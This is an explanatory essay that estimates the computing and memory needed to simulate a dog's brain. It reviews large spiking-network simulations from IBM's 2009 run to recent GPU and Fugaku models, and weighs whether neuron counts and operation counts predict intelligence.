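The highest figure is about 200,000 times the lowest. Using the retriever's cortex instead of the small dog's would raise Carlsmith's figure only from 2.7 × 10¹³ to 3.9 × 10¹³.

Moravec's and Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain differ by a factor of ten, and scaling by mass understates that gap. A dog's brain weighs about 6 percent as much as a person's but has only 2.6 percent as many neurons, because primates pack their neurons more tightly. If Moravec's estimate were scaled by neurons instead of mass, the figure for a dog would fall to 2.6 × 10¹². Mass can be a very poor guide to the number of neurons. A brown bear's cortex weighs more than three times as much as a dog's but has only about half as many neurons. Mass may still be a fair guide to the number of synapses, whose density seems to vary less among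 mammals.

Bostrom's figure is higher mainly because he assumes a higher firing rate. At one signal a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, Bostrom's formula gives a dog 5.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, about twice Carlsmith's scaled figure.

The Blue Brain figure is about 2.3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, or 1,900 times as much computing as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs. The project divided each neuron into many small compartments and calculated the currents in each one to reproduce what happens along the dendrites. The figure is also the computer's peak speed, which the model may not have needed or fully used. It is better evidence of what one very detailed simulation used than of what a dog's brain requires.

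Collins estimated that each neuron needs even more computing. For a fruit fly with 135,000 neurons, he multiplied the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to simulate a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron by the number of signals reaching all the fly's synapses each second, which gave 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This seems to count the same computation many times. The 1.2 million FLOP/s already covers a full second of a neuron's activity, so the computing for synapses should be added, not multiplied. Multiplying 1.2 million FLOP/s by the number of neurons gives only about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for the fly. For a dog, Collins's method would give nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times the figure in the table.

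A reasonable central guess for a dog is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The engineer Eric Drexler reached a compatible result by comparing AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. According to AI Impacts, he put the capacity of the human brain below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and scaling by neuron count gives less than 2.6 × 10¹³ for a dog. But Carlsmith's full range for the human brain covers a factor of 10,000, so the scaled range for a dog is just as wide, from about 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

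### The trouble with the cerebellum

Bostrom's formula gives all neurons the same number of synapses, which is far too many for most of a dog's neurons. Three-quarters of a dog's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only about four inputs each. The dog's cerebellum would have 8.4 × 10¹² synapses at 5,000 per neuron, but only about 7 × 10⁹ at four per neuron. Leaving out the cerebellum reduces the formula's result from 5.6 × 10¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

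That goes slightly too far, because granule cells also send signals to Purkinje cells, which are much larger and have enormous numbers of synapses. If each granule cell made 300 of these connections, the cerebellum would have about 5 × 10¹¹ synapses. That would still be about a sixth of the number in the rest of the brain, assuming 5,000 per neuron there.

Granule cells matter much less when an estimate for the human brain is scaled down to a dog's, because humans have many of them too. About 19 percent of human neurons are in the cortex, compared with 23 percent of a dog's, so scaling Carlsmith's guess by all neurons gives nearly the same answer as scaling it by cortical neurons alone.

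Granule cells matter in a program that updates every neuron a thousand times a second, however few inputs each neuron has. Izhikevich's model, at 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, would need 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for all the dog's neurons, and three-quarters of that would go to the cerebellum. The rest of the brain would need 7.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Using a simpler model for granule cells would save a lot of arithmetic but very little memory, because synapses take up most of the memory.

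### How many synapses does a dog have?

Outside the cerebellum, a dog has about 576 million neurons. At 5,000 synapses each, that makes

576,000,000 × 5,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹² synapses

The figure of 5,000 synapses per neuron is Bostrom's assumption for people. Measurements for dogs and other carnivores are hard to find, but figures for other mammals suggest 5,000 may be too low. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or about 11,000 synapses per neuron. At that rate, a dog would have about 6 × 10¹² synapses. Mahon reports that neurons in most large-brained species have longer dendrites with more spines, so a dog's neurons could have more synapses than a mouse's.

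Volume gives another estimate of the number of synapses. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* found an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one region of the human cortex and cites 0.49 for another. If a dog's cortex were equally dense throughout, its 65 grams would hold about 3 × 10¹³ synapses, ten times the first estimate. That must be too high, since the 65 grams include white matter, which is mostly fibres and has few synapses. The true number is probably between 3 × 10¹² and 3 × 10¹³.

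### Fitting the synapses into memory

At one byte per synapse, even the low estimate comes to about 3 terabytes. Moravec's rule of thumb gives a similar answer. He noticed that computers had always tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second (MIPS), so they could run through their whole memory in about a second. Customers kept the ratio steady by buying more of whichever was holding them back. He estimated that the human brain also fits this pattern, with 100 million megabytes of synapses and 100 million MIPS of computing. A dog's brain with 6 million MIPS would then need about 6 terabytes.

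The table compares a dog's brain with two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer Rubin. The dog's figures assume 3 × 10¹² synapses, one byte per synapse, and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

| | H100 | Rubin | Dog's brain (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s (peak, 16-bit) | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 3 terabytes |
| Data read from memory each second | up to 3.35 terabytes | up to 22 terabytes | 0.3 to 3 terabytes |

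On the central estimate, one H100 can do about thirty times the arithmetic a dog's brain needs, but storing the synapses would take 36 of them. Ten Rubin chips could store them, but would have no memory left for anything else. As with a human brain, the machine would need the extra chips for their memory, and most of their arithmetic units would be idle.

One byte per synapse is also optimistic. It can record the synapse's strength, but the program must also store which neuron the synapse leads to. Identifying one neuron among 2.25 billion takes four bytes, and recording the signal's delay might take one more. At six bytes per synapse, the total rises to about 17 terabytes, or 216 H100s. If the dog has 3 × 10¹³ synapses, it rises to 180 terabytes, or more than 2,000 H100s.

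The machine needs memory that is both large and fast. A few ordinary solid-state drives could store 3 terabytes more cheaply, but each reads only about 10 gigabytes a second, and the program may have to read up to 3 terabytes of synapse data each second. Keeping up would take about 300 drives, even if they could read scattered data as quickly as data stored in one place.

Programmers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model, once avoided storing 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths for a brain simulation by having the program work out the anatomy again at every time step. This works if a simple rule determines the connections, but no simple rule could regenerate everything a particular dog has learned. A functional equivalent of the brain might need far less memory, because many synapses in a real brain may be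 redundant, but somebody would first have to find out which ones.

A dog's brain also uses far less power than the chips would. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the human brain at about 15 watts and assumes that power rises in proportion to the number of neurons, which would give a dog's brain about 0.4 watts. Colossus draws about 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 36 chips would need 54,000 watts.

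### Why spikes waste an accelerator's speed

An H100 reaches its rated speed only if it does about 300 operations with each byte it fetches, as it can when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. A program that simulates synapses can hardly reuse the data it fetches. When a spike arrives, the program fetches the synapse's strength, adds it to the receiving neuron's running total and may not need it again for a second or more. If each addition requires a new byte, an H100 can do at most 3.35 × 10¹² additions a second, about 0.3 percent of its rated speed. That would be just enough for a dog's synapses if each received one spike a second and one chip could hold them all. More complicated synapse models would use more of the chip's rated speed, because it could do more arithmetic with each byte.

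Updating the running totals is also a problem. A program can store a neuron's 5,000 outgoing synapses side by side and read them together, but each leads to a different neuron, so the program has to change totals scattered across memory. The H100 moves data in 32-byte blocks, so changing a two-byte total means reading 32 bytes and writing 32 back. At one spike a second per neuron, this traffic would come to about 180 terabytes a second, more than the 120 that 36 H100s can handle together. The program could avoid most of it by keeping the totals in the small, fast memory on each chip. With 16 million neurons per chip, the totals would take up about 32 megabytes, which might just fit.

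An alternative is to give the chip the full tables it was designed for. A table of every possible connection among 576 million neurons would have 3.3 × 10¹⁷ entries, and only about one in 115,000 would stand for a real synapse. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a program could keep only smaller tables for groups of nearby neurons. If one entry in ten were then a real synapse, the tables would have about 3 × 10¹³ entries. Going through them all every millisecond, with one multiplication and one addition per entry, would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 60 H100s. But reading the tables that often would take the memory bandwidth of about 8,600 H100s. Almost all of this work would be unnecessary, because if neurons fire once a second on average, 99.9 percent of the inputs in any given millisecond would be zero.

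Companies that run language models have the same problem with reuse and solve it by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch. Batching would help much less with a spiking brain, because each neuron fires so rarely. If a machine ran 300 copies of the same dog in different situations, a given neuron would fire in fewer than one of them, on average, in any millisecond. It would take about 300,000 copies to use each synapse 300 times per fetch. The copies would also have to share the same synapses, which they could do only until they started to learn different things.

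The brain's low firing rate keeps Carlsmith's estimate down, but it also makes it hard for an accelerator to benefit from the saving. Chips that kept memory and processing together, as Hillis proposed, would spend much less time moving data. In a comparison of natural and artificial thinkers, Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialized for the task. He added that a specialized machine has to be replaced when the task changes, rather than reprogrammed like a general-purpose one. This is a serious drawback for simulating a dog's brain, because nobody yet knows how much detail the simulated neurons need.

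## What have simulations of mammal-sized brains achieved?

In 2009, supercomputers first ran networks with roughly as many neurons and synapses as a dog's brain, although much slower than real time. These networks didn't have the connections of any particular animal or behave like one.

### IBM's cat-scale run

Between 2006 and 2009, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha simulated larger and larger pieces of cortex on the company's Blue Gene supercomputers. Modha (2009) lists the runs in *Archives for 2009*. In December 2006 the team simulated 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, which it put at 40 percent of mouse scale. By April 2007 it had reached the scale of a rat's cortex, with 56 million neurons and 448 billion synapses. Both simulations ran about ten times slower than real time.

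For the largest run in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, a network they considered larger than a cat's cortex. They used a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The network had about three times as many neurons as Jardim-Messeder and colleagues counted in the cortex of their dogs, and its synapse count falls within the 3 to 30 trillion estimated above for a dog.

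The network used point neurons, simple models that leave out the dendrites, though they did become less responsive after heavy firing. The synapses were more elaborate. They imitated four types of channel found in the cortex, and their strengths could change with experience. Nobody had a wiring diagram of a cat's brain, so the team generated the connections from statistics on the cat's visual cortex.

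If the neurons fired once a second on average, the program needed about 643 seconds to simulate one second, and more if they fired more often. Modha puts the slowdown at 100 to 1,000 times, and at 83 times for a model 4.5 percent the size of the human cortex. The rat-sized network had run faster partly because it used time steps of one millisecond. The cat-scale network used steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so the program had to update every neuron ten times as often.

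The simulation probably spent most of its time delivering spikes, updating synapses and fetching data from memory, so a shortage of arithmetic doesn't explain the slowdown. The machine could do about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, some 17 times the central guess for a dog. At 13 operations per update, as in Izhikevich's model, updating all 1.6 billion neurons for one simulated second would take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or less than half a second at the machine's peak speed. The fastest reported run took 83 seconds per simulated second.

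Memory also determined how large the networks could be. From the first run to the last, the number of processors grew 36-fold, memory 144-fold and synapses 177-fold. Dividing memory by synapses gives between 16 and 20 bytes per synapse in every run. Adding memory and processors let the team simulate a larger brain, which is consistent with Gustafson's argument.

When the team sent a signal into the cat-scale network, the signal spread between groups of neurons in a pattern similar to one seen in real brains. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as the cortex often does during sleep. In one film, the IBM logo spread through the simulated cortex, but Modha warned viewers that the network wasn't learning the logo. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation didn't reproduce cat behavior such as chasing rats.

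### Markram's objection

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, complained to IBM's chief technology officer within days. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the announcement a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". In the full letter, which the GitHub user jbenet (2012) posted online, he objected that point neurons have no branches and no detailed ion channels. He thought anyone with a large enough computer could run such a network using existing programs, and that the result was nowhere near as complex as an ant's brain.

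Modha had never claimed to have built a working cat's brain. Before the announcement, he said the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that when journalists called it a cat brain, he told them it was a "cat-SCALE simulation".

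Markram was right that the name would mislead people. Two years later, Fischetti (2011) wrote in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* that the group had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat.

But he seems to have underestimated the engineering. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student whose university was working with IBM's competitors, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other simulators could handle 147,000 processors. Chandler was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between processor cores. NEST, one of the programs Markram had named, ran a slightly larger network, but not until 2013.

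Neuroscientists still haven't settled how much detail matters, so it's unclear whether point neurons are good enough. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that Markram's choice of the neuron as the basic unit might also be wrong, since the synaptic spine or the ion channel could be what makes a brain work.

### A dog-sized network on the K computer

The 2013 run came even closer to the size of a dog's whole brain. Researchers from Japan and Germany used NEST on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer (Mcowan, 2013, *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain*). Their network had 1.73 billion neurons, about 77 percent as many as a dog has, and 10.4 trillion synapses.

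The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. At that speed, an hour's walk would take a simulated dog 100 days, and its first year of life would take 2,400 years. Even if the network had been able to learn from experience, it would have run too slowly to learn much that way.

The run used about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of memory. The synapses alone would fill about 250 terabytes at 24 bytes each, four times the six-byte estimate above.

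The network described in Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* was less realistic than the title suggests. Its neurons were simple and randomly connected because the researchers wanted to test the limits of the computer and the software. Mcowan compares the test to building a motorway network and filling it with simulated cars without yet studying the holiday rush. The test showed that many processors could hold a network of this size and deliver its spikes. It couldn't show whether a brain of this size would work, because a brain's connections are not random.

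A large number of neurons is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself. Popular Science also mentions a 2012 IBM simulation with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a person has. If only the number of neurons mattered, computers would have overtaken the human brain that year.

### What more detail costs

Researchers can answer Markram's complaint about simple neurons by simulating fewer neurons in more detail. Dueweke (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex that the Allen Institute and several Japanese organizations ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Like the Blue Brain Project, the team divided each neuron into many compartments, and it based the cells and their connections on the Allen Institute's databases.

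Fugaku can do more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 800 times as many as IBM's 2009 machine, but this model has about a 160th as many neurons as IBM's. If the model used the whole of Fugaku, that works out to nearly 130,000 times as much computing power available per neuron. This comparison ignores differences in speed and efficiency, and Dueweke doesn't say how much slower than real time the model ran. But with the same computing power per neuron, a dog's cortex would need about 53 Fugakus.

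Even with so much hardware, the model has only about 2,600 synapses per neuron, while the density figures used earlier for mouse cortex imply about 11,000. The published simulation also shows the cortex at rest, not controlling a mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a "technical milestone" and expects larger models to follow. Researchers could use such a model to test how damage or a seizure spreads through the cortex, which doesn't require the model to behave like a mouse in every respect.

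### Human-sized networks, run and projected

Much of the recent growth in simpler networks has come from GPUs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* describes running a version of NEST on up to 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The largest network had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, close to the low estimate for a dog, and its connections were again random. Its neurons fired about eight times a second, while Carlsmith thinks the average in a brain is probably once a second or less, so the GPUs had to deliver far more spikes than a real brain with that many synapses would produce.

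Each GPU held about 2.5 billion synapses. At that density, simulating a dog's brain with 3 trillion synapses would take about 1,200 GPUs, though better software could reduce that number. Storing the synapses alone, at one byte each, would take 36 newer GPUs.

The same team also ran a more realistic network, a model of 32 areas of a macaque's cortex involved in vision. Each area is represented by a patch of one square millimetre with a natural density of neurons and synapses. Using one GPU for each area, the team simulated one second of activity in about 15 seconds. The K computer took 40 minutes, but its network had about 400 times as many synapses.

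The team didn't run a human-sized network. Leonardo's computing centre had rules that prevented larger tests, so the researchers had four processes each build one GPU's share of a much bigger network. They measured the memory and time this took but didn't simulate any activity. From these tests, they estimated that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses. They estimated that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has.

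Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had already shown that such a network could run on JUPITER. The paper supports a weaker claim, that the network should fit into the machine's memory. The test left out the exchange of spikes, so it doesn't show how fast the network would run. Markus Diesmann, who leads the project, expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex thinks researchers can make brain-sized simulations but not "simulations of the brain".

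Fudan University's Digital Brain has simulated 10 billion neurons on thousands of GPUs without storing individual synapses. This saves a lot of memory, as it did for Izhikevich, but the program would need separate storage for anything an animal had learned.

Neuromorphic machines, whose chips imitate spiking neurons, have also reached the neuron count of a dog's brain. Intel's Hala Point has room for 1.15 billion neurons and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey for about 2 billion, though these figures are capacities rather than the sizes of simulated brains. Both machines have few synapses per neuron, about 110 in Hala Point and 50 in Darwin Monkey. Hala Point holds 128 billion synapses in total, so it would take about 23 such machines to hold even 3 trillion (arithmetic).

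The table lists the main networks that researchers actually ran. The memory given for Leonardo is the combined capacity of the GPUs used (arithmetic).

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, part of a mouse's cortex, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | 4,096 processors | 1 TB | 10 |
| IBM, rat-scale, 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | Point | 32,768 processors | 8 TB | 10 |
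| IBM, cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point | 147,456 processors | 144 TB | 83 to 1,000 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 processors | 1,000 TB | 2,400 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | — | 15 |
| Leonardo, random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | 1,024 GPUs | 66 TB | — |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | up to 158,976 nodes | — | — |

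Hardware still limits these simulations, mainly through memory and communication. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A single modern GPU could do the arithmetic for the whole mouse brain, but the simulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the GPU has at most 288 gigabytes.

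At the same rates, a dog's brain would need between 7 × 10¹⁴ and 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 34 to 68 terabytes of memory (arithmetic). About 120 to 240 of those GPUs would have enough memory, and AI companies already own much larger machines. A company could buy the hardware to simulate a dog's brain, but it wouldn't know what data to load into it.

### Missing wiring and unknown strengths

A wiring diagram of a dog's brain would have to record trillions of connections, and nobody has made one even for a mouse. To map the connections, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

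According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain mapped this densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. That volume is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain and, by calculation, would be about 0.001 percent of a dog's.

Cost is a large part of the problem. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a mouse's brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Checking the traces by hand would add $7 billion to $21 billion. A dog's brain has about 170 times the volume of a mouse's and 32 times as many neurons. If imaging costs rise in proportion to volume and checking costs in proportion to the number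 of neurons, scaling up the mouse estimate gives $35 billion to $50 billion for imaging a dog's brain and $225 billion to $675 billion for checking. The images of the dog's brain would take up about 170 exabytes, or 170 million terabytes.

These prices are falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The latest AI tools also make far fewer tracing mistakes, which could greatly reduce the cost of checking, to about the cost of imaging. A map of a dog's brain would still be very expensive.

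Even a perfect map of the brain's connections would leave out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect, but they reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so two dogs with the same number of synapses could know quite different things.

Researchers can try to work out the missing values by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matches. But the best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and use an optical method that misses many individual spikes. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells. Several different sets of values also often fit a passive recording equally well, and to choose between them, researchers have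 to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

Ideally, the map and the recordings would come from the same animal, but such data are extremely rare. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behavior of whole groups of neurons. For these reasons, Zanichelli and colleagues call the models "severely data-constrained" and consider the lack of data a more basic problem than the hardware.

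### How far smaller animals have got

Simulations have come closer to real behavior in animals small enough for researchers to map completely. Researchers now have about ten wiring diagrams of *C. elegans*, and models that combine its neurons with a simulated body and surroundings can reproduce some basic behaviors. This is an advance on what Carlsmith described in 2020, but the models still don't reproduce everything the worm does.

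The fruit fly shows how much a wiring diagram can help. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Researchers have since mapped the adult fly's whole brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the map correctly predict how neurons respond and what particular circuits do in feeding and grooming. A fly's brain has about 135,000 neurons, and the network on the K computer had nearly 13,000 times as many (arithmetic). One GPU can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. The fly models have taught researchers more about behavior than the K computer's network did because their connections come from a real fly.

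Researchers have also modeled the much smaller brain of the young zebrafish. They can record activity in about 80 percent of it while the animal is alive, and they are still finishing its wiring diagram. Models built from partial wiring diagrams have predicted the activity of circuits that control eye movements. Other models, with simulated bodies, reproduce how the fish responds when its surroundings seem to move.

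These models are hard to judge because the field has no standard test. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, but a random network could meet that requirement, so they also scored models from 0 to 3 on ten features. No model did well on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. The researchers want future tests to include behavior in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of normal activity.

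They plan to collect complete maps and recordings from worms, flies and fish, and use them to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does. Researchers could then apply those findings to a mammal whose brain they can map but not fully record. The method would have to work especially well for a dog, because the largest recording so far, of a million neurons, would cover less than 0.05 percent of its brain.

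## Does matching a brain's operation count bring matching intelligence?

An operation count measures how much a machine computes, whatever program it runs. An Nvidia H100 can do about thirty times as much arithmetic each second as a dog's brain probably needs, but it can use that arithmetic to forecast the weather or draw a video game.

Hardly anyone who uses these counts in forecasts disputes this. They usually make the weaker claim that software follows hardware. While computers are thousands of times too slow for a task, nobody can test a program that does it, and few people try to write one. Once the hardware is cheap, many researchers can try many programs, and one of them may work. How convincing this argument is depends on how much of intelligence comes from the amount of computing and how much from the program.

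### The same task with fewer operations

A better program can speed up a task more than decades of improvements in chips. For example, a computer searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million may need a million comparisons if it reads from the top. If it instead checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the right one, and repeats this with the rest, it needs about 20.

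Most algorithmic improvements are less dramatic. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 comparison of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. For the games, Grace estimated how much stronger a program gets when its hardware doubles in speed, and attributed any remaining improvement to software. In many of the fields, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast.

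Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Then they related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F, which is the total FLOP used to train it:

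C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, a family of language models from Meta. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so they differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

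exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. The three generations of Llama give factors of 4, 5 and 20, with confidence intervals that stretch from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The estimate is also for training a model, while the estimates for a dog are for running a brain, and the computing needed for each may fall at different rates. If both fell at the same rate, two years of progress would cut the computing needed for a functional equivalent of a dog's brain from 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to less than 10¹² (arithmetic).

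Much of this progress may depend on already having a large computer. Ho and colleagues also estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed without them. Together, the features they tested saved less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, judging by published results, saved less than another factor of 10, so they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

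Most of the rest seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that has to work through a text one token at a time even during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for larger ones rely on a long extrapolation.

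If they are right, people who say that software follows hardware have a good point, because a researcher with a small computer would have seen only part of the Transformer's advantage. But an LSTM and a Transformer trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, so the operation count alone is a poor guide to what a machine has learned.

### Neuron counts and clever animals

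Animals provide another test, because their brains evolved to very different sizes but are made of similar parts. The table's carnivore counts come from Jardim-Messeder and colleagues. The elephant counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), and the whale counts come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025).

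| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 2.1 billion | 438 million |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | about 58 billion (arithmetic) | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

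The brown bear's cortex weighs 222 grams, over nine times as much as the cat's, but has about the same number of neurons. The bear's cerebellum has more than nine billion. If Carlsmith's figure for the human brain is scaled by all neurons, matching a bear's brain takes about four times as much computing as matching a dog's, but half as much if the figure is scaled by cortical neurons alone. The choice of neurons therefore determines which brain is estimated to perform more operations, and that has to be settled before asking whether more operations make an animal more intelligent.

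The elephant's neuron count is weaker evidence than it seems against linking operation counts to intelligence. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, and nobody thinks it is three times as intelligent, but about 97.5 percent of its neurons are in the cerebellum. Most of those are granule cells, which add little to an estimate of operations based on synapses.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who worked on all the counts above, thinks the count that matters is the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the pallium, the corresponding region in birds. She argues that the cortex does the brain's most complex processing and that its number of neurons limits how complex that processing can be. Brain mass is a poor substitute, because in most groups of mammals larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. This happens much less in primates, which is why a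 person has five times as many cortical neurons as a whale whose brain is nearly twice as heavy. She and her colleagues suggest that when the cerebellum has an unusually large number of neurons, they serve the senses and movement, such as control of the elephant's trunk.

Humans have the most cortical neurons, followed by chimpanzees with six or seven billion, and then elephants, monkeys, dogs and cats. Most people would probably rank their intelligence in roughly that order. The theory also helps to explain why some birds are clever. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger share of them are in the forebrain. The *NSF Workshop Report* notes that crows can match some primates on cognitive tests despite having much smaller brains. In an informal survey, more than 80 non-experts read about the behaviour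 of two kinds of parrot and two kinds of monkey. They thought the larger-brained animals acted smarter, but they favoured neither the monkeys nor the parrots as a group.

An earlier study estimated that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, about twice as many as a chimpanzee, which seemed to be a serious problem for this theory. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have since arrived at 3.2 billion, and they think the earlier researchers examined too little of the brain. Those researchers used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Neurons are so sparse in a whale's cortex that many of the tiny areas they checked would have had none. The new count comes from a single whale, and from a group whose theory is supported by a low number. But the group's figure for the other cells in the cortex is reasonably close to the old one, so a general failure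 of the counting method is less likely.

### How good a predictor is it?

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) withdrew their argument about whales after the new count, but they still doubt that neuron numbers reliably indicate intelligence. They took up the subject because Herculano-Houzel had used estimated neuron counts to suggest that *Tyrannosaurus rex* might have had primate-like cognition.

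One of their complaints is that hardly anyone has tested the idea directly. Their opponents cited 16 articles as evidence for a close link between forebrain neurons and cognition, but none used neuron counts. Many studies rely on brain size instead. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, for example, reports that self-control and general cognitive ability are strongly related to absolute brain size. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues mention a test in which carnivore species with larger brains tended to be better at opening a puzzle box, but relative brain size also predicted success. Testing bears would be a good way to separate brain size from neuron count as explanations, since bears have large brains but few cortical neurons.

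Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that used measured neuron counts and also accounted for the tendency of related species to resemble each other. It found that birds with more neurons in the pallium more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild. However, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* points out that such innovation also correlates with both absolute and relative brain size.

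If extra neurons make an animal more intelligent, individuals with more neurons should do better than others of their species. Guppies bred for larger brains fit this prediction, but laboratory mice don't. People seem to show a moderate effect, which differs between the sexes.

Body size may also partly explain neuron counts. Caspar and colleagues calculated that it accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals. A large animal may need many of its neurons to sense and move its body. If so, its neuron count is a weaker guide to how well it solves problems. Body size can't be the whole explanation, because a crow has far more neurons than a reptile of the same weight.

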